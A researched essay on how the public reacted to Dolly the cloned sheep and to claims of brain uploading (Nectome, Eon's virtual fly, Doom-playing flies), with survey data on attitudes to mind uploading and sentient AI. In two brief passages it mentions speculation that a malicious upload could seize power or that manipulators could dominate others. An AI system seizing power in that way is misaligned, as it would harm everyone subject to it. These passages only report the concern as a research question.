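Nelkin and Lindee argue that Dolly frightened people more because she seemed familiar than because she was new. Journalists and their readers already knew stories about cloning from decades of novels and films, usually ones in which scientists tamper with life and suffer for it. As early as 1938, a British magazine covering a tissue laboratory in Cambridge had asked its readers, "Could you love a chemical baby?"

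Nelkin and Lindee also found many jokes, and many worries about money, such as whether companies would patent clones and sell children like any other product. Most of the jokes and fears relied on the idea that a person's genes determine everything about them, so that a clone of Einstein would be another Einstein. Nelkin and Lindee chose their examples to illustrate the range of reactions, so their work can't establish how common each one was.

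Studies of the press in Britain and the United States reached somewhat different conclusions. *Power without Responsibility* (1998), on the British coverage, found failures of accuracy and balance but treated them as less important than deeper problems between science and society. Most British adults said the mass media were their main source of information about science.

Priest (2001), in *Cloning*, studied leading American newspapers and concluded that the furore was notable more for changing how people argued about biotechnology than for any lasting effect on opinion or policy. News coverage began to discuss ethics routinely, which it had rarely done before. But the same institutions kept control of the research, and the debate may have distracted the public from other questions about biotechnology.

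Priest was largely right about the United States. Opinion there has barely moved since 2001, and Congress never passed Clinton's bill. In 2001 the Bush administration said it would support a law making human cloning a federal crime, but later that year the Senate failed to pass even a six-month moratorium on cloning human embryos. A likely reason is that nearly everybody opposed cloning babies but the public was split over cloning embryos for medical research, and any ban had to deal with both.

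Outside the United States, her judgement about policy came too early, because she published it two months before the Council of Europe's treaty took effect and before Britain, Cyprus and Canada passed their laws. By 2017, more than 40 countries had banned human cloning, according to Pew Research Center's *20 years after Dolly the sheep’s debut, Americans remain skeptical of cloning* (2017). Not all of those bans were responses to Dolly. McKie described human cloning as already illegal in Britain in 1997, and the European Parliament complained only that some member states had no law against it.

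Most of these measures also changed little in laboratories. They prohibited something no reputable scientist was trying to do and generally left alone the work that had produced Dolly. Bans in countries such as Canada did hinder scientists, because they also covered cloning embryos for research. Within about two years of the announcement, other teams had cloned adult mice in Hawaii and calves in Japan and New Zealand. Dogs, cats, pigs and horses followed. Several laboratories cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, which Pew attributes partly to the genetic errors that cloning can cause.

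### Why Dolly became a trigger

A trigger event, as defined earlier, has to prompt political action, and Dolly did that within days. Several features of the case seem to have helped:

- Dolly was a copy of an adult. Her birth therefore implied that somebody might one day copy a living person, or a dead one.
- The public could see her. She was a single healthy animal with a name, and photographers could visit her.
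- People already had stories to explain her, from *Frankenstein* to *The Boys from Brazil*.
- The result surprised biologists too, and it came with DNA tests and a paper in *Nature*, so experts could not easily dismiss it.
- A ban on human cloning cost politicians almost nothing, because hardly anybody wanted to do it.
- Official bodies were ready to act. Clinton had a new bioethics commission, and the Council of Europe had adopted a convention on biology and medicine in November 1996, to which it could attach a protocol.
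- Seed, Zavos and the Raelians kept the threat alive for years.

Dolly probably provoked such a strong reaction mainly because she was cloned from an adult. A year before she became famous, the same laboratory had announced two sheep cloned from embryo cells, Megan and Morag. Like Dolly, they had names and could be photographed. Hotz says the announcement attracted almost no notice, while McKie wrote that it made news worldwide. Even if McKie is right, the political response was nothing like the one to Dolly in 1997. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission attributed the overwhelming public concern to the prospect of a "delayed" twin of an existing person.

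Governments acted before scientists had confirmed the result. In February 1998, Hotz pointed out that nobody had yet repeated Wilmut's experiment. By then, Clinton had sent his bill to Congress and 19 countries had signed a treaty.

The public reaction to Dolly may have depended more on her being visible than on how disturbing the science was. In 2015 a scientist announced that he had grown a small human brain from skin cells, roughly as developed as that of a five-week foetus. In *Clone me up, Scotty*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu remarked on the "comparative silence" that followed and suggested, half joking, that growing a copy of someone's brain came closer to cloning a person than anything done to a sheep. Unlike Dolly, the brain was a piece of tissue in a laboratory, with no face for newspapers to show.

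## How have people reacted to claims of brain uploading so far?

Three claims about brain uploading have reached a wide public. In 2018 a start-up called Nectome proposed to preserve people's brains so that scientists could upload them later. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and six months later hobbyists made virtual flies play video games. None of these seems to have had political consequences. They are weak evidence of how people would react to an emulated mouse, but they are the closest available.

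### Nectome and the "100 percent fatal" service

Nectome became widely known on 13 March 2018 through MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*. The company wanted to preserve the brains of dying people so well that scientists could one day scan them and run them as computer simulations. It wrote on its website, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?"

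Nectome's method needs a fresh brain, so technicians would put a terminally ill customer under general anaesthesia, attach a heart-lung machine, and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of the neck while the customer was still alive. Co-founder Aurelia Song, then known as Robert McIntyre, described the procedure as "100 percent fatal". Nectome believed that California's law on doctor-assisted suicide would permit it. Twenty-five people had each paid a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list, including Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI.

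The company also had respectable backing. Its technique had just won an $80,000 prize for preserving a pig's brain with every synapse visible under an electron microscope. The company held a $960,000 federal grant, about a third of which paid for work in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT.

Much of the coverage of Nectome was mocking, as in Korosec's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018). Neuroscientists were angrier. In the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*, Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute called the company's basic proposition "just false" and feared that some people would kill themselves to donate their brains. Michael Hendricks of McGill University told MIT Technology Review that leaving brain banks to future generations was "comically arrogant". Even Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and would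 probably choose the procedure if he were dying, worried that Nectome might seem to be enticing people to commit suicide.

On 2 April, less than three weeks after the first report, the MIT Media Lab said it was ending its contract with Nectome, citing the company's scientific premises and some of its public statements. The lab explained that nobody knew which molecules a preserved brain must keep to retain its memories, or how to tell whether a simulated brain was conscious. Scientists had "called bullshit", according to Boing Boing's *MIT cuts ties with company promising to provide digital immortality* (2018).

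Nectome quickly removed the line about backing up minds from its website, and Song told Live Science that the company had no plans to embalm a living person. In March, Song had spoken of soon trying the procedure on somebody planning an assisted suicide. Hayworth told Gizmodo Australia that MIT's decision was reasonable after such bad press, but he worried that other neuroscientists would now regard the whole subject as tainted.

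These objections were mostly about deaths and false hope, which made them closer to ordinary worry about risk than to a Frankenstein reaction. Linnarsson's complaint would have been much weaker if the method had been proven to work. Hendricks's would still have applied, but he was accusing rich people of selfishness, not of creating life when they had no right to. The public also had very little to see. Nectome had preserved one human brain, from a woman who had died two and a half hours earlier, and was inclined to leave the picture out of its presentation to investors because some people found it unpleasant.

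Nectome and the idea behind it survived the scorn. In October 2026, *Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) listed Nectome among about half a dozen companies offering to preserve brains or bodies, but noted that it still didn't provide the service Altman had put money down for. Costandi also reports a survey of more than 300 American doctors, over a quarter of whom thought it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow a future revival.

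### How Eon's fly worked

Song now advises Eon Systems, the company behind the second episode. Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking around a sandpit in search of banana, stopping now and then to clean itself. A cloud of flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain appeared beside the fly, with the caption "simultaneous brain emulation".

Behind the video was a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, for example, or imaginary dust collects on the antennae, and software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
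2. The Berkeley group's 2024 brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and converts their activity into an instruction such as "go forward", "turn left", "groom" or "feed".
4. Ready-made controllers carry out the instruction by moving the virtual body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

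The brain model determined, in a limited way, what the fly did and when. One type of neuron set the walking speed and two others steered. The controllers handled everything else, including the rhythm of the steps and the position of every joint. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine.

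The comparison is fair as engineering, but it also shows why the video was poor evidence. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), points out that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation calls this a "puppet effect" and adds that the flickering dots showed only the "decorative" visual system. The video's layout made it easy to think, wrongly, that those dots were making the fly walk.

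### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted the video first. A couple of days later, on 8 March, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), went further, writing in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." In the same thread, Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" but admitted that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the brain's original body.

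The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour, could not work out what that number meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). It matches the share of testable predictions that Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which had no body, got right. If Andregg took the figure from there, it does not measure how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real fly.

Eon's technical explanation, published on 10 March, had a very different tone. It called the fly "very much a work-in-progress", credited the other researchers whose work Eon had combined, and gave a long list of what was missing.

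By then the first version had reached millions of people. Elon Musk replied "wow", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly "a living being". Websites that recycle viral posts asked whether humans were next. Zeleznikow-Johnston guesses that the technical post alone would have reached a few hundred neuroscientists, and thinks Eon chose the bolder words to reach more people, since a start-up needs investors and excitement attracts them.

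Even among people who knew nothing about neuroscience, not everyone was enthusiastic. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, quoted one X user who said that reality had caught up with *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology going wrong, and another who asked "how is nobody freaking out about this". On a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, Braathen accepted the claim and argued that if researchers had copied a fly's whole brain, the copy ought to feel pleasure and pain, so people might improve the world by running millions of contented emulated flies.

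Others tried to check the claims. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes rebuilding the demonstration from published parts. The blogger was thrilled when the simulated fly seemed to choose to walk towards sugar, but was disappointed after looking more closely at what the neurons involved do.

### The experts' objections

Specialists responded quickly, and many were furious. Hayworth, who had advised Eon privately, said his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and that the company had ignored it. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports a longer statement in which he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who would one day really upload a fly. Hayworth, Zeleznikow-Johnston and the Carboncopies Foundation all want uploading to succeed. The angriest critics thus had a stake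 in the field's reputation, and hardly any of them objected to copying an animal.

Researchers outside that circle were also critical. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that the company had "under-delivered" and pointed out that the fly does not fly. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington, who led the team that used a worm's wiring to control a fly's body, told The Transmitter that there was "so much BS out there". The philosopher Jonathan Birch thought that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because even a successful emulation would leave out the rest of the animal.

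Andregg stood by the claim, telling The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept." He described different levels of upload and compared Eon's fly to the first rough version of a product.

He has a point, since Sandberg and Bostrom also recognised several levels of success. But Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that if a model built partly from a wiring map counts as a partial upload, the 2024 model was already one before Eon used it, and so are many others. Andregg also didn't use the word "partial" in his announcement. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, came close to conceding the argument when he told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

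The choice of word seems to have mattered more than the science. Eon's virtual fly got millions of views once somebody described it as "uploaded". Brunton had already seen Eon present it on a poster at a neuroscience conference in 2025. In 2024, the developers of the virtual body had published videos of it walking and navigating that looked remarkably similar to Eon's, with no connectome involved. Neither the poster nor the earlier videos seem to have attracted much attention outside the field.

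### Flies that played Doom

The third episode began on 3 September 2026, when Janelia, Google and their partners released the male fly's wiring map. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed the map driving a fly's movements in the building game Minecraft. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* ("Don't laugh, you really are worse at games than a digital fly", 2026), in less than two weeks people had flies playing Beat Saber, parking cars, slicing kebab meat and posting on LinkedIn.

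A software engineer at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase got a model of a fruit fly's brain to play Doom, a shooting game from 1993. According to the engineer's explanation in PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*, each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and software translates the model's activity into moves. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons receive a signal meant to teach the fly.

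Such a demonstration shows the connectome at work only if the picture on the screen excites the right sensory neurons, the fly's own wiring turns that into motor signals, and those signals control the game. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available failed at one or more of these steps. The Beat Saber fly, trained too heavily on one track, barely used what it saw. Some projects added a flexible AI program, and others trained the connectome itself as if it were an ordinary AI network. Mineault thinks both kinds are cool, but says that in them "the connectome is beside the point".

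Most of the press treated all this as a joke. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported that modders had "forced" the fly to play Doom, under the line "Still better than some of my teammates." On X, people launched joke cryptocurrencies named after the fly, set it to work as a day trader, and claimed to have made it bisexual.

Some reactions were darker than the jokes. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared the experiment to *Black Mirror* and captioned a picture of the game "Not a bad place to live out a nightmare scenario." One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault responded to this worry by telling readers in bold type that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. But he was glad to see the public playing with a scientific dataset.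 Experts reacted with much less anger in September than in March, probably because the hobbyists weren't using a scientific claim to raise money for a company. Smith's fly and the others also came with a disclaimer. Huxiu reports that participants described their work as computation based on real wiring that did not copy consciousness.

### Why flies may be a poor test

No parliament, ministry or regulator appears to have responded to the fly claims of March or September, or to Nectome. MIT is the only institution known to have changed course. By the definition used here, none of the three was a trigger event. Nobody has counted the reactions as Hotz counted stories about Dolly, but the published ones are mostly amusement and excitement, with some unease and a good deal of irritation among professionals.

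If people are unconcerned about emulating a fly's brain, that doesn't show they would accept emulation of other animals. People swat flies without a second thought, and few would recognise an individual one. But a mouse has a face, people keep mice as pets, and a mouse's brain has the same basic plan as a human's. Similarly, the public showed little concern during the decades when biologists cloned tadpoles, but became concerned when they cloned a sheep.

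On 16 September, the same month as the Doom flies, a team led from Stanford described mice in which human brain tissue had grown to fill much of the skull. The senior author spoke of "extraordinary measures in terms of ethical oversight", according to Cara (2026), in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*. Four days later came Landymore's *Scientists Unleash Franken-Mice With Brains That Are Nearly Half Human* (2026). Most of the fly stories didn't make this kind of reference to Frankenstein. The comparison is imperfect because the mice were living animals, and the mixing of human and mouse may have disturbed people more than the fact that they were mammals. One website's choice of headline is also weak evidence of public opinion.

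The choice of an insect can't fully explain the reaction, though. Dolly alarmed people because of what she implied about human beings, and Andregg spelled out the same implication for the fly. His announcement promised an upload that "should feel like you", free from illness and death. People heard that humans were next and still mostly laughed or cheered. This may be partly because several scientists publicly explained within a week or so that Eon hadn't uploaded a fly, whereas experts could not easily dismiss Dolly.

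### What false alarms do

Critics of Eon worry most about the damage to their own field. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that calling small steps breakthroughs devalues the real ones and draws money to whoever makes the boldest claims. The Carboncopies Foundation fears a "winter" in which the field loses both funding and trust. It cites cold fusion, which physicists still distrust after a premature press conference in 1989. It also cites José Delgado's publicity in the 1960s for controlling animals by radio, which it believes set back research on brain stimulation by decades.

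The comparison to cold fusion is harsher than Eon deserves, because cold fusion never produced the promised energy, while the fly's wiring map and the 2024 brain model are both real. But the fear is reasonable, because in such a small field even one funder feeling fooled could matter a lot.

Repeated false alarms could weaken or strengthen the public's reaction to a real emulation. If a real emulated mouse is the fourth or fifth "upload" people have heard of, they might pay little attention to it. A viewer who remembers the fly in Minecraft may assume that scientists did all this years ago.

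These claims might also prime people to react more strongly. Nelkin and Lindee thought Dolly was frightening partly because novels and films had made her familiar, and the fly stories are adding to a similar set of images of emulation. Somebody who has already joked about a fly trapped in a video game can easily picture what a company could do to a mouse. Braathen's post also shows that a false claim can start a sincere moral argument, which can continue after the claim is discredited.

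The history of cloning gives slightly more support to priming. The false alarm over the split human embryo in 1993 did not stop the public from reacting to Dolly four years later. After Dolly, the unproven announcements by Zavos and the Raelians even helped bring about laws. But by then politicians knew that cloning an adult mammal was possible, and nobody yet knows whether emulating one is possible. Until somebody does, false claims will probably keep producing jokes and rebuttals. Scientists who have publicly rejected several claimed uploads may be much harder to ignore if they later accept one.

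## What do people say about mind uploading when they are asked?

Surveys include people who would not have joined the online jokes and arguments about the uploaded fly. Most ask about uploading a person rather than an animal, and all those described here predate the fly claims of 2026. On average, people are lukewarm about uploading, whereas pollsters found near-unanimous opposition to human cloning.

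### The scientist who uploads himself

Much of the evidence comes from a University of Helsinki group that studies moral reactions to new technology. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans who took part online, 381 visitors to a Finnish public library, and 303 Finnish students.

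All the participants read a version of the same story and then judged its main character. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) gives a later version in full. By 2050, Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist, believes he has worked out how to move a human mind into a computer. He injects himself with a swarm of cell-sized machines, which copy his brain cells into the computer one by one and replace each cell with a machine that follows the computer's instructions. When the computer holds a complete simulation of his brain, it disconnects the machines. Henry's body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

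In the later study, readers answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how moral and how appealing Henry's decision was, whether he should be punished, and whether the law should allow what he did. The researchers combined the answers into one score, with higher numbers meaning more approval.

Two details of the story probably affect the scores. Readers learn that Henry wakes up, so they have no reason to fear that he has simply killed himself, which probably raises approval. They also learn that he went ahead without permission for human experiments because getting it would take too long. This probably lowers approval, since a reader who thinks scientists should follow the rules could disapprove of what Henry did without objecting to uploading itself. It is hard to say which detail matters more.

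### Average approval

The 2021 study had 1,007 English-speaking participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports further answers from the same people, including how much they approved of what Henry did. Average approval was 4.58 among those who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in one. The average for the whole group works out at about 4.2, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

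Readers' scores clustered around the average, near the middle of the scale, rather than splitting between 1s and 7s. The margins of error in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 20% of people gave scores below 3 and about 7% gave scores below 2. So only a small minority strongly condemned Henry, though a small minority can still be vocal.

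The 2018 studies measured disgust directly. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated Henry's actions an average of 2.9 for being disgusting or "dirty", and library visitors in one of the Finnish studies rated them 2.7. Most of these readers felt little of the revulsion that a Frankenstein reaction requires.

### Who approves and who condemns

The story disgusted few people, but those who are easily disgusted in general tended to judge Henry more harshly, as did people who care about moral purity. The researchers measured concern for purity by asking, for instance, whether chastity is an important virtue. They measured sexual disgust separately, by asking how disgusting people would find such things as hearing two strangers have sex. Science fiction fans were more approving.

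The table shows how many points approval changed when a person scored one point higher on one trait and the same on the other traits in the analysis.

| Sample | Moral purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | −0.25 | Not reported | +0.10 |
| 160 Finnish library visitors | −0.27 | Not reported | +0.24 |
| 221 Finnish library visitors | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
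| 303 Finnish students | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

These effects are modest but consistent. Among the students, people with the lowest and highest possible purity scores would differ by less than one point of approval on average. In the other samples, they would differ by about one and a half points. The group's best statistical model explained only about a third of the variation between people, and the one for the students explained 9%.

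Fear of infection doesn't seem to be the reason. People who worry about germs were no more likely to condemn Henry, and the results were similar when he swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who are sensitive to sexual disgust may object to treating a mind as a thing to be used, but the studies didn't test this. Political conservatism explains part of the opposition, but in the 2021 study sexual disgust still predicted disapproval after the researchers controlled for people's politics.

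The destination of Henry's mind also made no detectable difference. In one of the library studies, it went to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, depending on the version. But only about 40 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Nelkin and Lindee thought that stories about cloning had made Dolly more frightening. The science fiction result could mean that stories about uploading instead make people more accepting. If so, years of films and games could soften the public's reaction to an emulation. But people who like the idea of uploading may be more likely to become science fiction fans. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because they measured interest in science fiction and attitudes to uploading at the same time.

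### Utilitarians and manipulators

Laakasuo and colleagues designed the 2021 study to test a worry among AI safety researchers that ruthless people would be the keenest to upload themselves and would use the power this gave them to dominate everyone else. Participants filled in questionnaires about their personalities and judged 12 moral dilemmas. In one, they could stop a runaway trolley from killing five workmen by pushing a stranger in front of it. People who find this acceptable lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

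Approval of Henry's decision had a correlation of 0.26 with utilitarian answers, −0.32 with sexual disgust, and 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no connection, so the connection with Machiavellianism is weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average Machiavellianism would also be above average in approval, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

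The researchers had publicly predicted beforehand that psychopathy, not Machiavellianism, would matter. The link with psychopathy was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their model, so they tried Machiavellianism instead. The Machiavellianism result needs to be repeated with new participants before anyone relies on it. Manipulative people may also have been more forgiving of Henry because he ignored the rules. And the researchers asked participants whether they approved of his decision, not whether they would make it themselves. The study is therefore weak evidence that uploading would attract the wrong people.

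### Fear of death

In the one study that measured fear of death, people who feared it more were slightly more approving of uploading. Approval rose by about 0.15 points for each extra point of death anxiety. The likely explanation is that readers saw uploading as a way to avoid dying, since the story says that Henry wakes up after his body drops lifeless to the floor. But the effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers took sexual disgust into account.

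The same study also claims, more surprisingly, that people who condemn suicide are more accepting of uploading, but this may be backwards. The paper describes higher scores on its questionnaire as meaning more approval of suicide, and higher scores went with more approval of uploading. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were more accepting of uploading, which is much less surprising. In either case, the connection faded when the analysis included people's moral values.

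*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* also found that people who felt most strongly that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved of uploading about one point less on the seven-point scale than those who felt this least. Perhaps people who expect to leave something behind feel less need for a digital afterlife. The analysis was exploratory and used the same 1,007 participants as the 2021 study, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

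### Religion in America and Finland

Americans who were more religious were more likely to condemn Henry, even after the researchers took moral purity and science fiction into account. Religious people in Finland also condemned him more, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for purity and respect for authority. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that religion means something different in Finland, one of the most secular countries in the West.

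The two countries may not differ, because the Finnish estimate came from only 160 people and its margin of error includes the American result. It is safer to conclude that religious people tend to be somewhat more opposed to uploading, partly because they tend to care more about purity. Consistent with this, people in the sample of 1,007 who believed in an afterlife were more opposed than those who didn't, by about 0.7 points, though even the believers' average was very close to the midpoint.

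### An hour with two uploaded characters

One short story may not give people much to think about. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues built a website that follows two fictional people through their uploaded lives. Nathan, from the Amazon comedy *Upload*, dies after a car accident and lives on in a luxurious virtual world. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned and wakes up almost 90 years later in an underwater base. He later finds that he is a copy who has been left behind. The 128 participants watched clips from both and answered questions along the way, spending 71 minutes on average.

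After watching the clips, 38% said they would upload if their body was dying. In an online survey of 82 people in 2020, 26% had said so, and almost twice as many had said they would not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that people have become significantly more favourable to uploading, but the evidence for this is weak. With samples this small, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups were also made up of different people, and only the later group had watched the clips. No control group answered the questions without watching the clips first, so they could have caused the change.

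The study is more useful for what people hoped for and feared. Participants picked their top three benefits and top three worries from lists. Being there for loved ones after death was the most popular benefit, with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98. The biggest worry was mental abuse or torture, with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning with 71. Hacking and being "just a copy or clone" had 66 each.

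Some of these worries are about ordinary risks, while others resemble a Frankenstein reaction. The four risks on the list, which were abuse, hacking, losing ownership of one's mind and hardware failure, together took about 37% of the points. The two objections that uploading goes against religion or natural laws took about 17%. The average score per item was therefore about the same for both kinds, so these participants seem to have felt both.

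Many participants found only some parts of uploading attractive. Most thought an uploaded life would be worth living, but most were also troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. When offered a fixed extension of life or immortality, just under a quarter wanted neither. One participant who was content to die wrote, "There is a charm in becoming compost." Another 41% preferred the fixed extension, and over a third preferred immortality.

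### Bans and rights for digital minds

The best samples come from surveys about artificial minds in general. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. The latest wave, from November and December 2024, reached 1,099 American adults chosen to match the population in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI able to have feelings and experiences, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

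A conscious emulation would arguably fall under such a ban, though most respondents were probably thinking of robots and chatbots. The Sentience Institute also found in 2021 that more than a third of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI.

Someone who cares about digital minds could want to ban them because they might suffer. The public could therefore oppose emulating a mouse out of sympathy for the mouse, without feeling any revulsion at the scientists. A parliament might respond to either sympathy or revulsion.

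Before the 2021 survey, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, who follow AI closely, expected about 24% of Americans to support a ban on AI sentience and about 15% to support legal rights. The actual figures were 58% and 37%. Part of the gap may come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements, which would raise both numbers. Even so, the forecasters were wrong by enough to justify some suspicion of anyone's guess about how the public would react to an emulation.

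### From a questionnaire to a news story

The AIMS researchers also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants for the 2021 uploading study and most of the participants for Thornton's. They used Prolific's "representative sample" option, but the answers differed significantly from the national sample's on 82% of the questions. Support for banning sentient AI was 57% on Prolific, nine points lower than in the national sample. Prolific users felt less threatened by AI and had less moral concern for it.

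They were also less religious, with 36% reporting no religion, compared with 22% of the national sample. In the uploading study of 1,007 people, about 65% were atheists or agnostics. Correcting for religion alone might not change much, since believers in an afterlife still gave an average of 3.91. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the difference between their two samples, so there is no simple way to correct for it. If attitudes to uploading follow the same pattern, the general public is probably more hostile to it than the Helsinki averages suggest, and more sympathetic to the emulations.

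An emulated mouse would also raise different questions from the story about Henry. He chose to be uploaded and gained a new life, while a mouse can't consent. A reader who is afraid of dying has a personal reason to like Henry's invention, but little reason to like an emulated mouse unless the news presents it as a step towards uploading people.

People also answer questionnaires calmly and alone. Only 31% of Thornton's participants said they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading before they began, so many of the others were probably forming an opinion on the spot. Such opinions can change quickly when people see pictures of a real event, and when politicians, scientists and friends take sides. People who say in a survey that they support a ban may also never act on it.

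An experiment could give a somewhat better idea of how people would react to a real emulation. Researchers could show some people a realistic news report about an emulated mouse and others a report about an ordinary brain map, ask both groups whether the government should fund or ban such work, and ask again a month later. If a real emulation is announced, the AIMS survey, which has tracked Americans' views on banning sentient AI since 2021, could also help show whether opinion has changed.

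## Would an emulated mammal provoke the reaction that Dolly did?

Surveys find that most people have mild opinions about uploading, and the fly claims of 2026 mostly produced jokes. Anyone who expects an emulated mouse to cause an uproar like the one over Dolly therefore has to explain what would be different about the mouse. The argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory shows the public an emulated mammal, and experts accept that it is real.
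2. People conclude that scientists will soon be able to copy human minds.
3. Many of them find this repugnant as well as risky.
4. Politicians respond with laws or funding bans.

No prominent researcher seems to have argued for all four. Savulescu came closest when he wrote, in a satire on cloning, that the kind of cloning people should fear is "cloning a human mind". But he didn't predict that people would fear it, and he said he would welcome a copy of himself, which could do his writing while he went surfing.

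People who work on emulation have mostly worried about things other than the public's reaction. The speakers at a 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety included Sandberg and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Wiley's summary, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), the speakers discussed whether emulation would help people keep up with AI and whether one malicious upload could seize power. The summary mentions neither Dolly nor public revulsion.

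The closest thing to a forecast is *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), which is about AI in general. It argues that two centuries of stories since *Frankenstein* have primed people to fear artificial minds, so a shocking event would only have to connect those fears to something real. The essay also cites the precedent of human cloning, which governments found fairly easy to ban once people saw it as immoral.

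### From a mouse to a person

If a mouse were emulated, people would probably start thinking about human emulation very quickly, because the makers of emulations encourage it. *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026), a mailing-list post, quotes a company's publicity for its fly model as saying that "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind". A company that makes this claim about mice after modelling a fly will presumably make it about people after emulating a mouse. Journalists went from Dolly to human cloning even though Wilmut's paper did not encourage them to.

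An emulated mouse is also easy to picture. Few people could explain what happens when a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg, but most would understand a headline about a mouse living in a computer.

Copying a mind would also challenge people's beliefs about souls, death and uniqueness more directly than cloning does. A clone starts life as a baby with none of the original's memories, whereas an emulated person might remember the original's wedding. People who believe that the soul leaves the body at death would have to decide whether the emulation had a soul, and those who believe that each person is unique would have to reconcile that belief with software that a technician can duplicate in minutes. Americans who objected that human cloning interfered with individuality would have more reason to object to emulation on the same grounds.

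The first emulated mouse might provoke less reaction than Dolly because it will probably be generic, whereas Dolly was a copy of a particular adult ewe. Roslin's earlier sheep, cloned from embryo cells, caused no political reaction. But most people may not notice the difference, since Eon's fly was generic too, and millions of people still saw it described as an upload.

### What Frankenstein did wrong

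People who call a scientist a Frankenstein usually mean that the scientist has meddled with nature. *Revisiting the lessons of Frankenstein* (Koplin and Massie, 2020) gives the example of He Jiankui, whom the press called "China's Frankenstein" after he announced the first gene-edited babies. Mary Shelley's 1818 novel supports this reading, but Shelley also accuses Frankenstein of something else.

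In the novel, a student named Victor Frankenstein assembles a body from dead parts and brings it to life. Its appearance horrifies him and he runs away. The creature learns to speak and read by watching a family through a hole in a wall, and hopes they will befriend it, but they drive it off. It starts killing people only after this rejection. It asks Victor to make it a companion. He agrees, but tears the companion apart before finishing it. The creature takes revenge by murdering his best friend and his bride.

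*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out that in the novel *Frankenstein*, nothing went wrong while Victor was making the creature, which became violent because nobody would accept it. Many film versions tell the story differently. Koplin and Massie conclude that Victor's worst moral error was failing to consider what he would owe to the being he was creating.

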